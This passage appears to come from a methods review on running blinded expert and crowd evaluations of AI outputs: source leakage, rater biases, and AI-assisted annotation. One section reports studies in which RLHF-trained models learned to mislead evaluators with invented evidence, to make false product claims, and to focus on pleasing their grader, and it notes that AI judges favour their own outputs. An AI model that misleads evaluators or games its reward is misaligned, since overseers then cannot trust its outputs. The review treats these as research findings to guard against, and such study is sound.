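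Patwardhan and colleagues don't report testing how often graders recognized a model, so the effect on the results is unknown, but it could have been large enough to matter. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, readers chose GPT-4's passages 7.5 points less often when the passages were correctly labeled. If graders penalized recognizable AI work by a similar amount, Claude's 47.6% would have been about 55% under perfect blinding. This estimate is only an illustration, since professional graders may react differently from lay readers judging literary style.

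GDPval also tested only finished work, not the reasoning behind it. The tasks were mostly well specified, and the models had one attempt and could not ask questions. Its results are therefore better evidence about how to run a blinded expert comparison than about how well experts judge reasoning traces.

Patwardhan and colleagues call this a first version and plan to make later ones broader and more interactive. The testing company Artificial Analysis has since built its own variant, which it updated in June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the updated version compares anonymized outputs from competing models and converts the results into Elo ratings, a scale developed for chess, with human experts' work set at about 1,000. An AI model judges the outputs, so this version adds no human expert verdicts.

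Hiding names may not be enough with AI judges either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions. They favored their own models' answers even when names were hidden, and showing the names slightly weakened this preference.

### Recognizing a model by its style

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers that reliably identify which of several models wrote a text. Formatting such as headings and bullet points accounts for some of the differences between models. Their texts also differ in meaning, so converting everything to plain text wouldn't make the models indistinguishable.

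AI text gets much of its recognizable style when developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model by giving them the same openings from essays, stories and articles and keeping the continuations to similar lengths. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 98.5% of the assistant models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. Most models in an expert evaluation will be assistants, so their outputs will have this style.

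*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a research survey, reports that readers distinguished GPT-3's news articles from human-written ones with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. They did better with longer texts.

Experts can also find it hard to tell AI writing from human writing. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 licensed clinicians, nearly all psychologists, compared advice from a Swedish newspaper column with advice from GPT-4. They identified the source correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had told GPT-4 to imitate the column's style and had removed telltale signs such as bullet points.

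Without such preparation, a model's usual style is more likely to show. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians compared ChatGPT 3.5's answers to 70 questions about medication with answers from a hospital's drug information center. The researchers removed phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and randomized the order, but had not given the model any instructions about style. All three evaluators also co-wrote the study, so they knew what it was testing.

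All three preferred the center's answers overall and found more factual errors in ChatGPT's. If they recognized ChatGPT's answers, they may have judged those answers more harshly, but they may also have recognized the answers by their errors. Blinding can't prevent recognition of this kind, because an annotator who knows a model's common mistakes may identify the model when they find one.

Length can also reveal which method produced an output. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, physiotherapists rated an AI answer of about 290 words and a human answer of about 55. A rater who expected AI to be wordy could have guessed the source of each answer from the lengths alone.

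In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. Asking both questions together may have influenced their choices, but the result still shows that organizers can't assume evaluators will always penalize an output they recognize as AI-generated.

These studies asked people to tell AI from humans. They didn't test whether experts can tell one model's reasoning from another's, which is what matters when comparing two models. Annotators who use one of the models every day are probably the most likely to recognize it, so organizers could ask candidates which models they use.

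### Making the outputs look alike

One remedy is to edit the outputs until they look similar. In the blinded stage of their study, Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave all the answers a similar layout, length and language style. Such editing makes the source harder to recognize, but it may also remove part of what the annotator should be judging. A uniform layout in GDPval would have hidden one of Claude's main strengths and many of the formatting errors that led GPT-5 to lose comparisons.

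Editing reasoning is riskier because a small change in wording can alter the logic. Suppose an answer to the filter question includes the sentence "If the filters fail independently, the pair lets through one in a hundred." An editor who sees the opening clause as one model's habitual hedging might delete it. The edited answer would then contain the same unsupported claim as Output A, and the annotator would mark an error that the model never made.

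Having an AI model rewrite both outputs in one style creates similar problems, since the model may correct some mistakes and introduce others. Matching the outputs' lengths requires adding or cutting content, a difficulty Yang and colleagues also faced when they tested whether the lawyers favored longer documents.

It's safer to standardize only the display. Organizers can use the same font, format headings and lists consistently, and delete names and self-references that aren't part of the argument. They should leave all other wording alone and keep the originals so someone can check the edits. If presentation matters, a separate group can judge it in the original versions.

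Changing the display may not change people's verdicts much. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared 30 pairs in which one version had more formatting. They preferred the more formatted version in 57% of 60 verdicts, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so they may have had no preference. Four of the five AI judges preferred it far more often.

Organizers can also ask every model for the same format in advance, as Yeadon and colleagues did with numbered steps. This avoids editing, but the instructions can change how well a model does. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully and avoid unusual characters, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Results from a comparison that uses such instructions may not predict how the models perform without them.

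### Asking annotators to guess the source

Asking annotators which method produced each output is a direct way to measure leakage. Clinical trials use a similar question to check whether patients could tell a treatment from a placebo, but *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* notes that there is no established way to ask the question or analyze the answers. "Don't know" should be an option, because otherwise guesses look like real beliefs.

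Bang's blinding index is one way to analyze the guesses. For each group, it is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of people in the group, including those who said they didn't know. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives 0.

*Field Assessment of a Novel Household-Based Water Filtration Device* shows why it is important to look at both groups. Households in the Democratic Republic of Congo received either a working filter or a placebo and later guessed which one they had:

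working filter: (97 − 2) / 99 ≈ 0.96

placebo: (17 − 74) / 93 ≈ −0.6

Most households with a placebo also thought they had a working filter, so people were mainly guessing "working" regardless of what they had. The first figure is therefore misleading on its own, because it suggests that blinding failed completely. Similarly, annotators in an AI evaluation who attribute every good output to the best-known model would seem to recognize that model when they were only following its reputation.

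Evaluators' guesses about the source are also hard to separate from their preferences. The clinicians in Franke Föyen and colleagues' study couldn't identify the source, yet about 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. They gave it an average of 4.12 out of 5 for emotional empathy, compared with 2.42 for advice they attributed to AI. They may have preferred a text because they thought an expert wrote it, or decided that an expert wrote it because they preferred it. The study can't show which, because the same clinicians made both judgments.

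Throwing out the verdicts of annotators who guessed correctly would therefore not leave a clean result. If one model is better and annotators expect it to be, correct guesses will be most common where the difference in quality is clearest. Removing those cases would make the models look more alike than they are.

Trials usually wait until the end to ask patients which treatment they think they received, but *Methodological and reporting recommendations for clinical trials in Nutritional Psychiatry* mentions a suggestion that asking earlier may be more accurate. By the end, patients may base their guess on whether they feel better. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* randomly assigned women to guess early or late so the researchers could compare the two.

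In a side-by-side evaluation, it is better to collect all the verdicts before asking annotators to guess the source of a sample of outputs and say what gave it away. Asking before a verdict invites annotators to think about the source while they judge, and asking between tasks may lead them to look for clues in every later task. Annotators' explanations of their guesses could point to clues that organizers can remove next time.

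A separate group of experts could guess which model produced each output, without judging quality. Organizers could first show them labeled examples from each model, to test whether people familiar with the models can recognize their outputs. Using a separate group costs more, but it keeps the guessing from affecting the verdicts. If the experts do no better than chance even after seeing examples, recognition probably didn't affect the main results much.

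### Giving experts enough context

Blinding can withhold facts that an expert needs. Suppose a reasoning trace contains the sentence "I checked the manufacturer's documentation, and the filters use different word lists." To judge it, the expert has to know whether the model could search the web. If it could, the sentence may be good evidence that the filters fail independently, but if it couldn't, the model made up the check and the sentence is a serious error.

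Organizers can usually tell graders which tools, files and instructions a model had without naming the model, just as GDPval gave its graders the original request and reference files. If only one of the two models had web access, however, graders may be able to tell from the list which model produced which output.

If annotators need information that blinding hides, they could first mark errors and give a verdict without it, then see it and revise their work. Organizers should keep both versions, as with marks made before and after annotators see an answer key. An annotator who adds a highlight because they learned that the model had no web access is correcting a gap in their knowledge. If the verdict changes but the marks and written reason don't, the annotator may just be reacting to the model's identity.

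## What annotators miss and how far expertise helps

Even when annotators don't know which model wrote an output, its tone, length and layout can each affect what they notice. Most experiments on this problem have tested crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, rather than experts. Studies comparing the two groups suggest that expertise matters much more for some judgments than for others.

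### What an overall score leaves out

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a single quality score reflects the errors in an output. Crowd workers judged AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, two at a time. One group checked each output for ten types of error. To keep the list of errors from influencing the scores, a separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

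The ten types were harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting outside a chatbot's scope (such as offering to make a call), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, misstating information from the request, and self-contradiction. Hosking and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the overall score from the errors:

predicted score = baseline − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

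Each *e* is 1 if the output has that error and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is the number of points deducted for that error. The deduction is largest for refusals and much smaller for factual errors and misstatements of the request, so an output could score well despite being wrong.

Four types had a weight of zero, but they were also the rarest, each appearing in under 1% of outputs. Harmful content, for example, appeared too rarely to show how much annotators minded it. The low weight for factual errors may mean that the people giving scores didn't care much about accuracy, or that one or both groups missed the errors.

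Some pairs included an output that answered a different request. Annotators correctly scored the mismatched output lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither error depends on the request. The instructions had even told them to judge facts independently of it. They didn't mark mismatched outputs more often for repetition or refusal. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which annotators quickly form an overall opinion and then see errors that fit it. Alternatively, claims about an unexpected subject may have looked more doubtful.

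In a side-by-side evaluation, a halo effect could lead annotators to give an output with one glaring mistake several tags it doesn't deserve. Marking errors can also affect the overall scores. For almost every error type, the overall scores from people who had checked for errors followed the errors more closely than the scores from people who hadn't. Annotators' verdicts after marking errors will therefore partly reflect the organizers' list of tags.

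### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowd workers. The researchers also checked a sample themselves and called these annotations "expert," though they were experts in language models, not in the subjects of the outputs.

| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
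|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most factual errors in the assertive outputs, while the crowd workers counted the fewest there. In cautious outputs, crowd workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did, but in assertive outputs they reported less than a tenth as many.

The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 outputs per row, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The crowd workers also had little incentive to look hard. They earned 60 pence per pair of outputs, and their median pay was above £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, even though the instructions told them to look up facts online. The gap therefore reflects differences in time and motivation as well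 as knowledge.

Researchers who plant errors in advance don't need experts to label them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 crowd workers each read one AI-written argument about whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Some arguments left out a necessary premise, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. The researchers also varied how confident the wording was.

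The crowd workers reported an error in 69.0% of arguments with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5% of arguments that had none. They reported errors in 50.4% of arguments with hedged wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording. These two rates are too low to cover only the flawed arguments, so they must include the sound ones. Confident wording may have made workers less willing to object to any argument, sound or flawed, as well as worse at spotting real errors.

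The low rate for omissions matters for reasoning traces, because Park and colleagues found omissions to be the most common error in arguments from six AI models. When the researchers tested AI models as checkers, naming the error types in the prompt raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. Asking human annotators what an argument needs but doesn't state might also help, though the study didn't test this.

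### Length, lists and jargon

Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers gave longer outputs higher scores, up to the point where repetition became a problem. The lawyers described earlier also tended to choose the longer document. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

As with the legal documents, the longer or more formal output may also be the better one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from quality by rewriting AI responses to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vague claims while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

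On average, these features made people slightly less likely to choose a response (a correlation of −0.12), but AI models trained to predict human preferences tended to give higher scores to responses that had them (+0.36). People chose responses with jargon and vague claims much less often than the models did, and flattery had roughly no effect on their choices.

Lists were an exception. The models strongly preferred them and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases, so people must usually have preferred them too. In 2,500 comparisons from an existing dataset, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that complex language barely changed how many factual errors crowd workers reported.

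For expert evaluations, the evidence gives more reason to worry about confident wording and lists than about jargon. A preference for lists may be reasonable if they make an argument easier to check, but it is a problem if a neat list hides a missing step.

### When training rewards approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the main model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people overlook confidently stated errors, this process could teach the main model to make them.

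Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. For the stories, they recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

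| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted human judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. Evaluators spent as long or longer on outputs from the trained models, so less effort doesn't explain the higher approval. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, it argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could still pass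 all the tests that evaluators wrote.

The story results are open to a serious objection. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give answers that sound right, but it can't learn to answer correctly.

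Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story settings with a newer model, the full stories and other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but reintroduced the missing-information problems, it did little better than guessing. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although its training data had a milder version of the same problem.

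*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that cutting texts short is common in training software and that withholding the story imitates human judges who don't have time to check a long source.

The objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but the evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge that couldn't check the facts. An annotator who lacks the time or knowledge to check a reasoning trace is in much the same position as that judge.

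Later work gives some reason to expect the problem to persist. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small Llama models giving shopping advice before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The share of answers claiming that a product had the feature a shopper wanted rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had information that the product lacked it. In separate tests, human raters barely agreed on which AI statements were empty, vague, unsupported or true but misleading (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18).

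*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later in its training. The researchers told the models what their grader and other authorities wanted. In coding tests, the later version generally reasoned about this information more, and the models considered the grader's wishes far more than anyone else's. This is evidence that training can draw a model's attention to whoever scores it, but the experiment didn't test whether people then miss more of the model's errors.

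### Professionals and crowd workers in translation

Translation offers a fairly direct test of expertise. Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, with the full document in view. Their average scores for English to German included these:

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
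| Human translation reworded as freely as possible | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

Professionals rated the best human translation 1.21 points better than the best machine translation, but for crowd workers the difference was only 0.20. Professionals also scored the freely reworded translation above every machine system, while crowd workers placed it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate.

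The crowd workers' ranking was much better than these small differences suggest. They ordered 42 of the 45 pairs of the ten entries the same way as the professionals. For Chinese to English, which had more errors and appears to be harder, they matched the professionals on only 27 of 44 pairs (the professionals tied the other one), while guessing would match about 22. Each segment received three professional ratings but only one from a crowd worker, which may account for some of the difference.

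Relevant experience alone isn't enough. WMT's official English-to-German scores came from a mix of researchers and translators, and their ranking matched the professionals' on 30 of the 45 pairs, fewer than the crowd workers' ranking did. These raters used a different scale and provided less than one usable rating for every two segments, so the result is weak evidence about their ability, but it does suggest that a poor procedure can cancel the benefit of knowledge. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that raters who see isolated sentences can't detect errors that depend on the surrounding text.

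Crowd workers also tend to be more lenient. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier comparison across 11 languages in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little.

There is less evidence on model reasoning, but one experiment tested readers who knew too little to judge it reliably. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, and those who also saw the model's reasoning trace did so 60.4% of the time.

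In Palod and colleagues' study, acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 76% when people saw a trace, while acceptance of wrong ones hardly changed (53% to 55%). This differs a little from the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. But each group had only 25 people, and those who saw the trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Readers need enough knowledge to check the steps, which is the main reason to hire experts.

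### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and general readers can also prefer different outputs. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI imitations of well-known authors without knowing which were which. The AI models either worked from instructions and examples or were trained further on an author's complete works.

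| Writing quality | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose AI working from instructions | 27% | 57% |
| Chose AI trained on the author's works | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement within the group, AI working from instructions (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement within the group, AI trained on the author's works (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The top row shows the study's odds ratios converted to percentages. For the first kind of AI, a study using only general readers would have reached the opposite conclusion from one using only trained writers.

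Trained writers agreed with each other far more than general readers did, but this doesn't prove they were better judges. People from similar writing programs may share tastes that other good readers don't. Also, the human excerpts were written by fellow writers in the study.

The trained writers may have been reacting partly to signs of AI authorship. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts written from instructions and 3% of those from the specially trained models. The more detectable an excerpt was, the less the trained writers liked it, but general readers didn't penalize detectability. Measured features of style, particularly clichés, explained about 16% of the writers' penalty. The rest could come from flaws that the researchers didn't measure or from a dislike of anything that sounded like AI.

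### Choosing and preparing annotators

Few studies measure how much it helps to select annotators carefully, train them or give them more time. Hosking and colleagues accepted only crowd workers with a perfect approval record, and these workers gave nearly all the mismatched outputs the lower score. The same pool of workers still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. Attention checks can screen out people who aren't reading, but they don't show whether someone can find a subtle mistake.

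A screening test should therefore use the kind of error that matters in the evaluation. Kakkar and colleagues' test of easily confused tags, described earlier, rejected a third of the candidates. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), 21 experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics or chemistry followed written guidelines to check AI solutions for shortcuts, then reviewed their own labels to correct mistakes. They found shortcuts in 35.2% of solutions, but only one expert labeled each solution, so the labels don't show how often two experts would agree.

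The value of training is harder to establish. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators warm-up examples and checked their error rates, yet the evaluators accepted 30% to 47% of wrong outputs even before RLHF. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much the training helped. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated annotators but didn't test this.

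Time limits probably matter more for long outputs. The stories in Wen and colleagues' study averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which would take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Evaluators had three minutes and used all of it. The researchers never varied the limit, so it's unclear how many errors evaluators would have caught with more time. In Park and colleagues' study of short arguments, excluding the fastest responses didn't noticeably change the detection rates, so haste doesn't seem to explain the errors missed there.

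Organizers can measure what their annotators miss by planting known errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so a check that uses only obvious errors will overestimate the share of errors that annotators catch.

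These two rates also allow a rough correction. Suppose annotators with the same rates flag 20% of the outputs in another evaluation, and *p* is the true share with an error:

0.20 = 0.44*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)

This gives a *p* of about 0.29, so the annotators would understate the problem by about a third. The correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. For reasoning traces, the planted errors should therefore include missing premises and confidently worded mistakes, which readers in Park and colleagues' study often overlooked.

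### Bias and legitimate disagreement

As noted earlier, annotators can agree because they share a bias. Careful experts can also disagree without any of them making a mistake, because they value different things. Suppose one answer to the filter question gives the correct range of 0% to 10%. Another says only that the miss rate could be as high as 10% and advises the company to test whether the filters miss the same messages. One expert may prefer the first answer for its complete range, and another may prefer the second for its practical advice.

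The clearest test for bias is to make a controlled change to the output. If an expert's verdict changes when the wording is made more confident but the argument stays the same, the wording has influenced a judgment that should depend on the argument. Length is harder to test this way, as the experiment with lawyers showed.

When two experts disagree, organizers can record their original verdicts and then show each expert the other's highlights. An expert who missed a false step will usually acknowledge it when shown. If both accept the same list of errors and still choose different outputs, they are probably weighing those errors differently. Clearer instructions about what the output is for might resolve that disagreement, but more training won't.

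## Using AI to propose or replace expert marks

An AI model can propose highlights for an expert to edit, or it can do the whole evaluation itself. A third arrangement is re-annotation, in which an expert revises a finished set of marks made by a person or a model. Starting from existing marks can save time and help the expert catch more errors, but the expert may also accept wrong marks or stop looking for unmarked errors.

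### Editing a model's highlights

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) added AI proposals to the ESA protocol. A GPT-4-based system highlighted possible errors in English-to-German translations. Professional translators then deleted, changed or added highlights and scored each translation. The researchers wanted the system to propose too many errors rather than too few, because deleting a false highlight is quicker than searching the text for a missed error.

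Translators with AI help took an average of 52 seconds per segment, about 10% less than the 58 seconds taken by translators without it. They finished with 1.63 highlights per segment instead of 0.45. The time per highlighted error fell by more than half, mostly because the model had already supplied 1.51 highlights per segment.

The evidence on how carefully the translators checked these highlights is mixed. They made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't become more careless. The researchers also repeated the attention test with random words and made sure that the model's highlights left out the damage. The translators highlighted the damage in 71% of cases, compared with 56% without AI help, but they lowered the score less often (76% compared with 86%). They accepted 84% of the model's highlights in the document just before a damaged one and 73%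 in the document just after, so they seem to have trusted the model less after seeing it fail.

However, random words are easy to spot. When the model highlighted nothing in an ordinary segment, the translators added nothing 88% of the time. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan take this as a sign that the model misses few errors, but the translators may have looked less closely.

With AI help, the correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533, and the correlation between scores calculated from their highlights rose from 0.327 to 0.671. This doesn't prove that the evaluations became more accurate, because two people who start from the same highlights will tend to finish with similar ones, even if the highlights are wrong. The translators with AI help also ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, as the GPT-4 annotator did on its own. The researchers warn that their method may favor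 systems that share a model with the annotator, and suggest using highlights from two different models.

### Why people accept suggestions

Accepting a suggestion is often less work than rejecting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures presented as an AI's readings of company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong figures than participants who only had to flag the ones they rejected. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

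Expert annotators could be more inclined to accept a model's highlights if they have to write a reason for deleting one but not for keeping it. Asking for a short reason either way would remove this incentive.

Testing a model against its own edited suggestions can also make it look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label the themes in conversations about vaccines and local problems. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but did not work faster. When the researchers tested the models against these labels, the models scored significantly higher. Organizers therefore shouldn't test a model against expert marks that it helped to produce.

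One safeguard is to show people the model's labels only after they have made their own judgments. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their speakers, did this and then had an expert review the disagreements. In several cases, the model had found something the annotators had overlooked. This order keeps the annotators' judgments independent but loses most of the time saved by using the model.

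### CriticGPT

OpenAI tested AI proposals on ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote passages from an answer and explain what was wrong with them. To create errors with known locations, contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They tried to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least one time in three.

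CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers missed bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments. The reviewers also sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, and some bugs were hard to find. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human one in 63% of cases.

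CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of these false or trivial complaints. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were more thorough than human critiques, though not more thorough than CriticGPT's own, and had fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT's own. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly helped by removing mistakes.

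The researchers also had CriticGPT review ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless," most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, another contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

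This comparison probably overstates how much reading a critique helps, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed mistaken criticisms. Even so, the comparison suggests that one person's rating of "flawless" is weak evidence that an answer has no serious errors.

### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

Researchers have since used critiques in other ways. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), for example, used a weaker model's critiques to improve a stronger model directly. A follow-up more relevant to human evaluation, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested which parts of an AI's work people should see.

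Researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, had crowd workers check the accuracy of sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of workers without AI help. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

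Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of workers different parts of the AI's output on these difficult sentences:

| What workers saw | Workers' accuracy when the AI was right | Workers' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

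Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When workers had evidence, their combined accuracy with the AI reached 91.3%. Part of this gain may have come from practice, because workers from earlier rounds could take part again.

In a later round, the workers had become better fact-checkers, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Experts might also gain little from such help, but the study didn't include any experts.

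For a reasoning trace, a model could show the expert two steps that may contradict each other, or the source passage that a step relies on, without ranking the outputs. This evidence can still mislead the expert, since the model may quote only what supports one conclusion.

### Revising earlier marks

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators revise complete sets of MQM marks on news translations. The marks came from the same translator, another translator or one of two AI systems, and the researchers didn't tell the translators which.

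| Who made the earlier marks | Languages | Earlier marks kept unchanged | New marks, as a share of earlier marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | Chinese to English | 81.3% | 30.1% |
| | English to German | 83.4% | 41.0% |
| Another translator | Chinese to English | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| | English to German | 67.3% | 54.6% |
| AI system | Chinese to English | 48.0% | 173.8% |
| | English to German | 47.5% | 202.1% |

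Even translators who revised their own work added many new marks, so a single pass by an expert seems to miss many errors. Translators added roughly two marks for every one that an AI system had made. One of the two systems was the GPT-4 annotator that Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan used, so it is harder to believe that this annotator misses few errors. The translators in the earlier study may have had a higher threshold for calling something an error, or may have relied on the model to find errors.

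Revision also increased the overlap between marks from separate groups of translators. F1 rose from 0.306 to 0.359 for Chinese to English and from 0.324 to 0.394 for English to German. Riley and colleagues compared only marks from people who had not seen each other's work, so shared starting marks can't explain the increase.

Overlap can also rise because people mark more text. But the groups' agreement on how translations of the same text compared in quality rose too, from 0.526 to 0.566 and from 0.572 to 0.659, so the improvement seems real. Even the revised marks overlapped little, though, and revising the marks requires a second round of expert work.

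Starting from AI marks avoids that extra round. It took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. In every comparison except one, which was a tie, the results were also closer to the marks that people had revised.

To test whether translators would defer to marks they were shown, the researchers added false ones to one document per language pair. They placed each false mark on one or two words or word fragments that none of the three original translators had marked, and labeled it a major error of a random type. The translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. Most translators kept few of them, but one kept 78.8%.

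Organizers should plant false marks and check each annotator's results separately, because an average can hide someone who accepts nearly every mark. The false marks should be more plausible than major errors placed on random words, which are fairly easy to reject. A well-written but wrong objection to a reasoning step may take several minutes to refute.

### Letting a model do the whole evaluation

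Replacing annotators saves far more money than helping them. Kasner and colleagues estimate that marking errors in 1,000 texts written from data costs about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. In the February 2026 version of their study, they compared six models with human annotators on that task, on translation and on propaganda detection, and found only moderate agreement.

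They then checked 216 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them and judged 49.5% correct. This is close to the 45% mentioned earlier for crowd workers, although the models' figure also covers propaganda, a harder task. Some of the models' false marks were pedantic, such as tagging a rounded number as misleading. The crowd workers were not experts and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the result doesn't show how the best current models compare with specialists.

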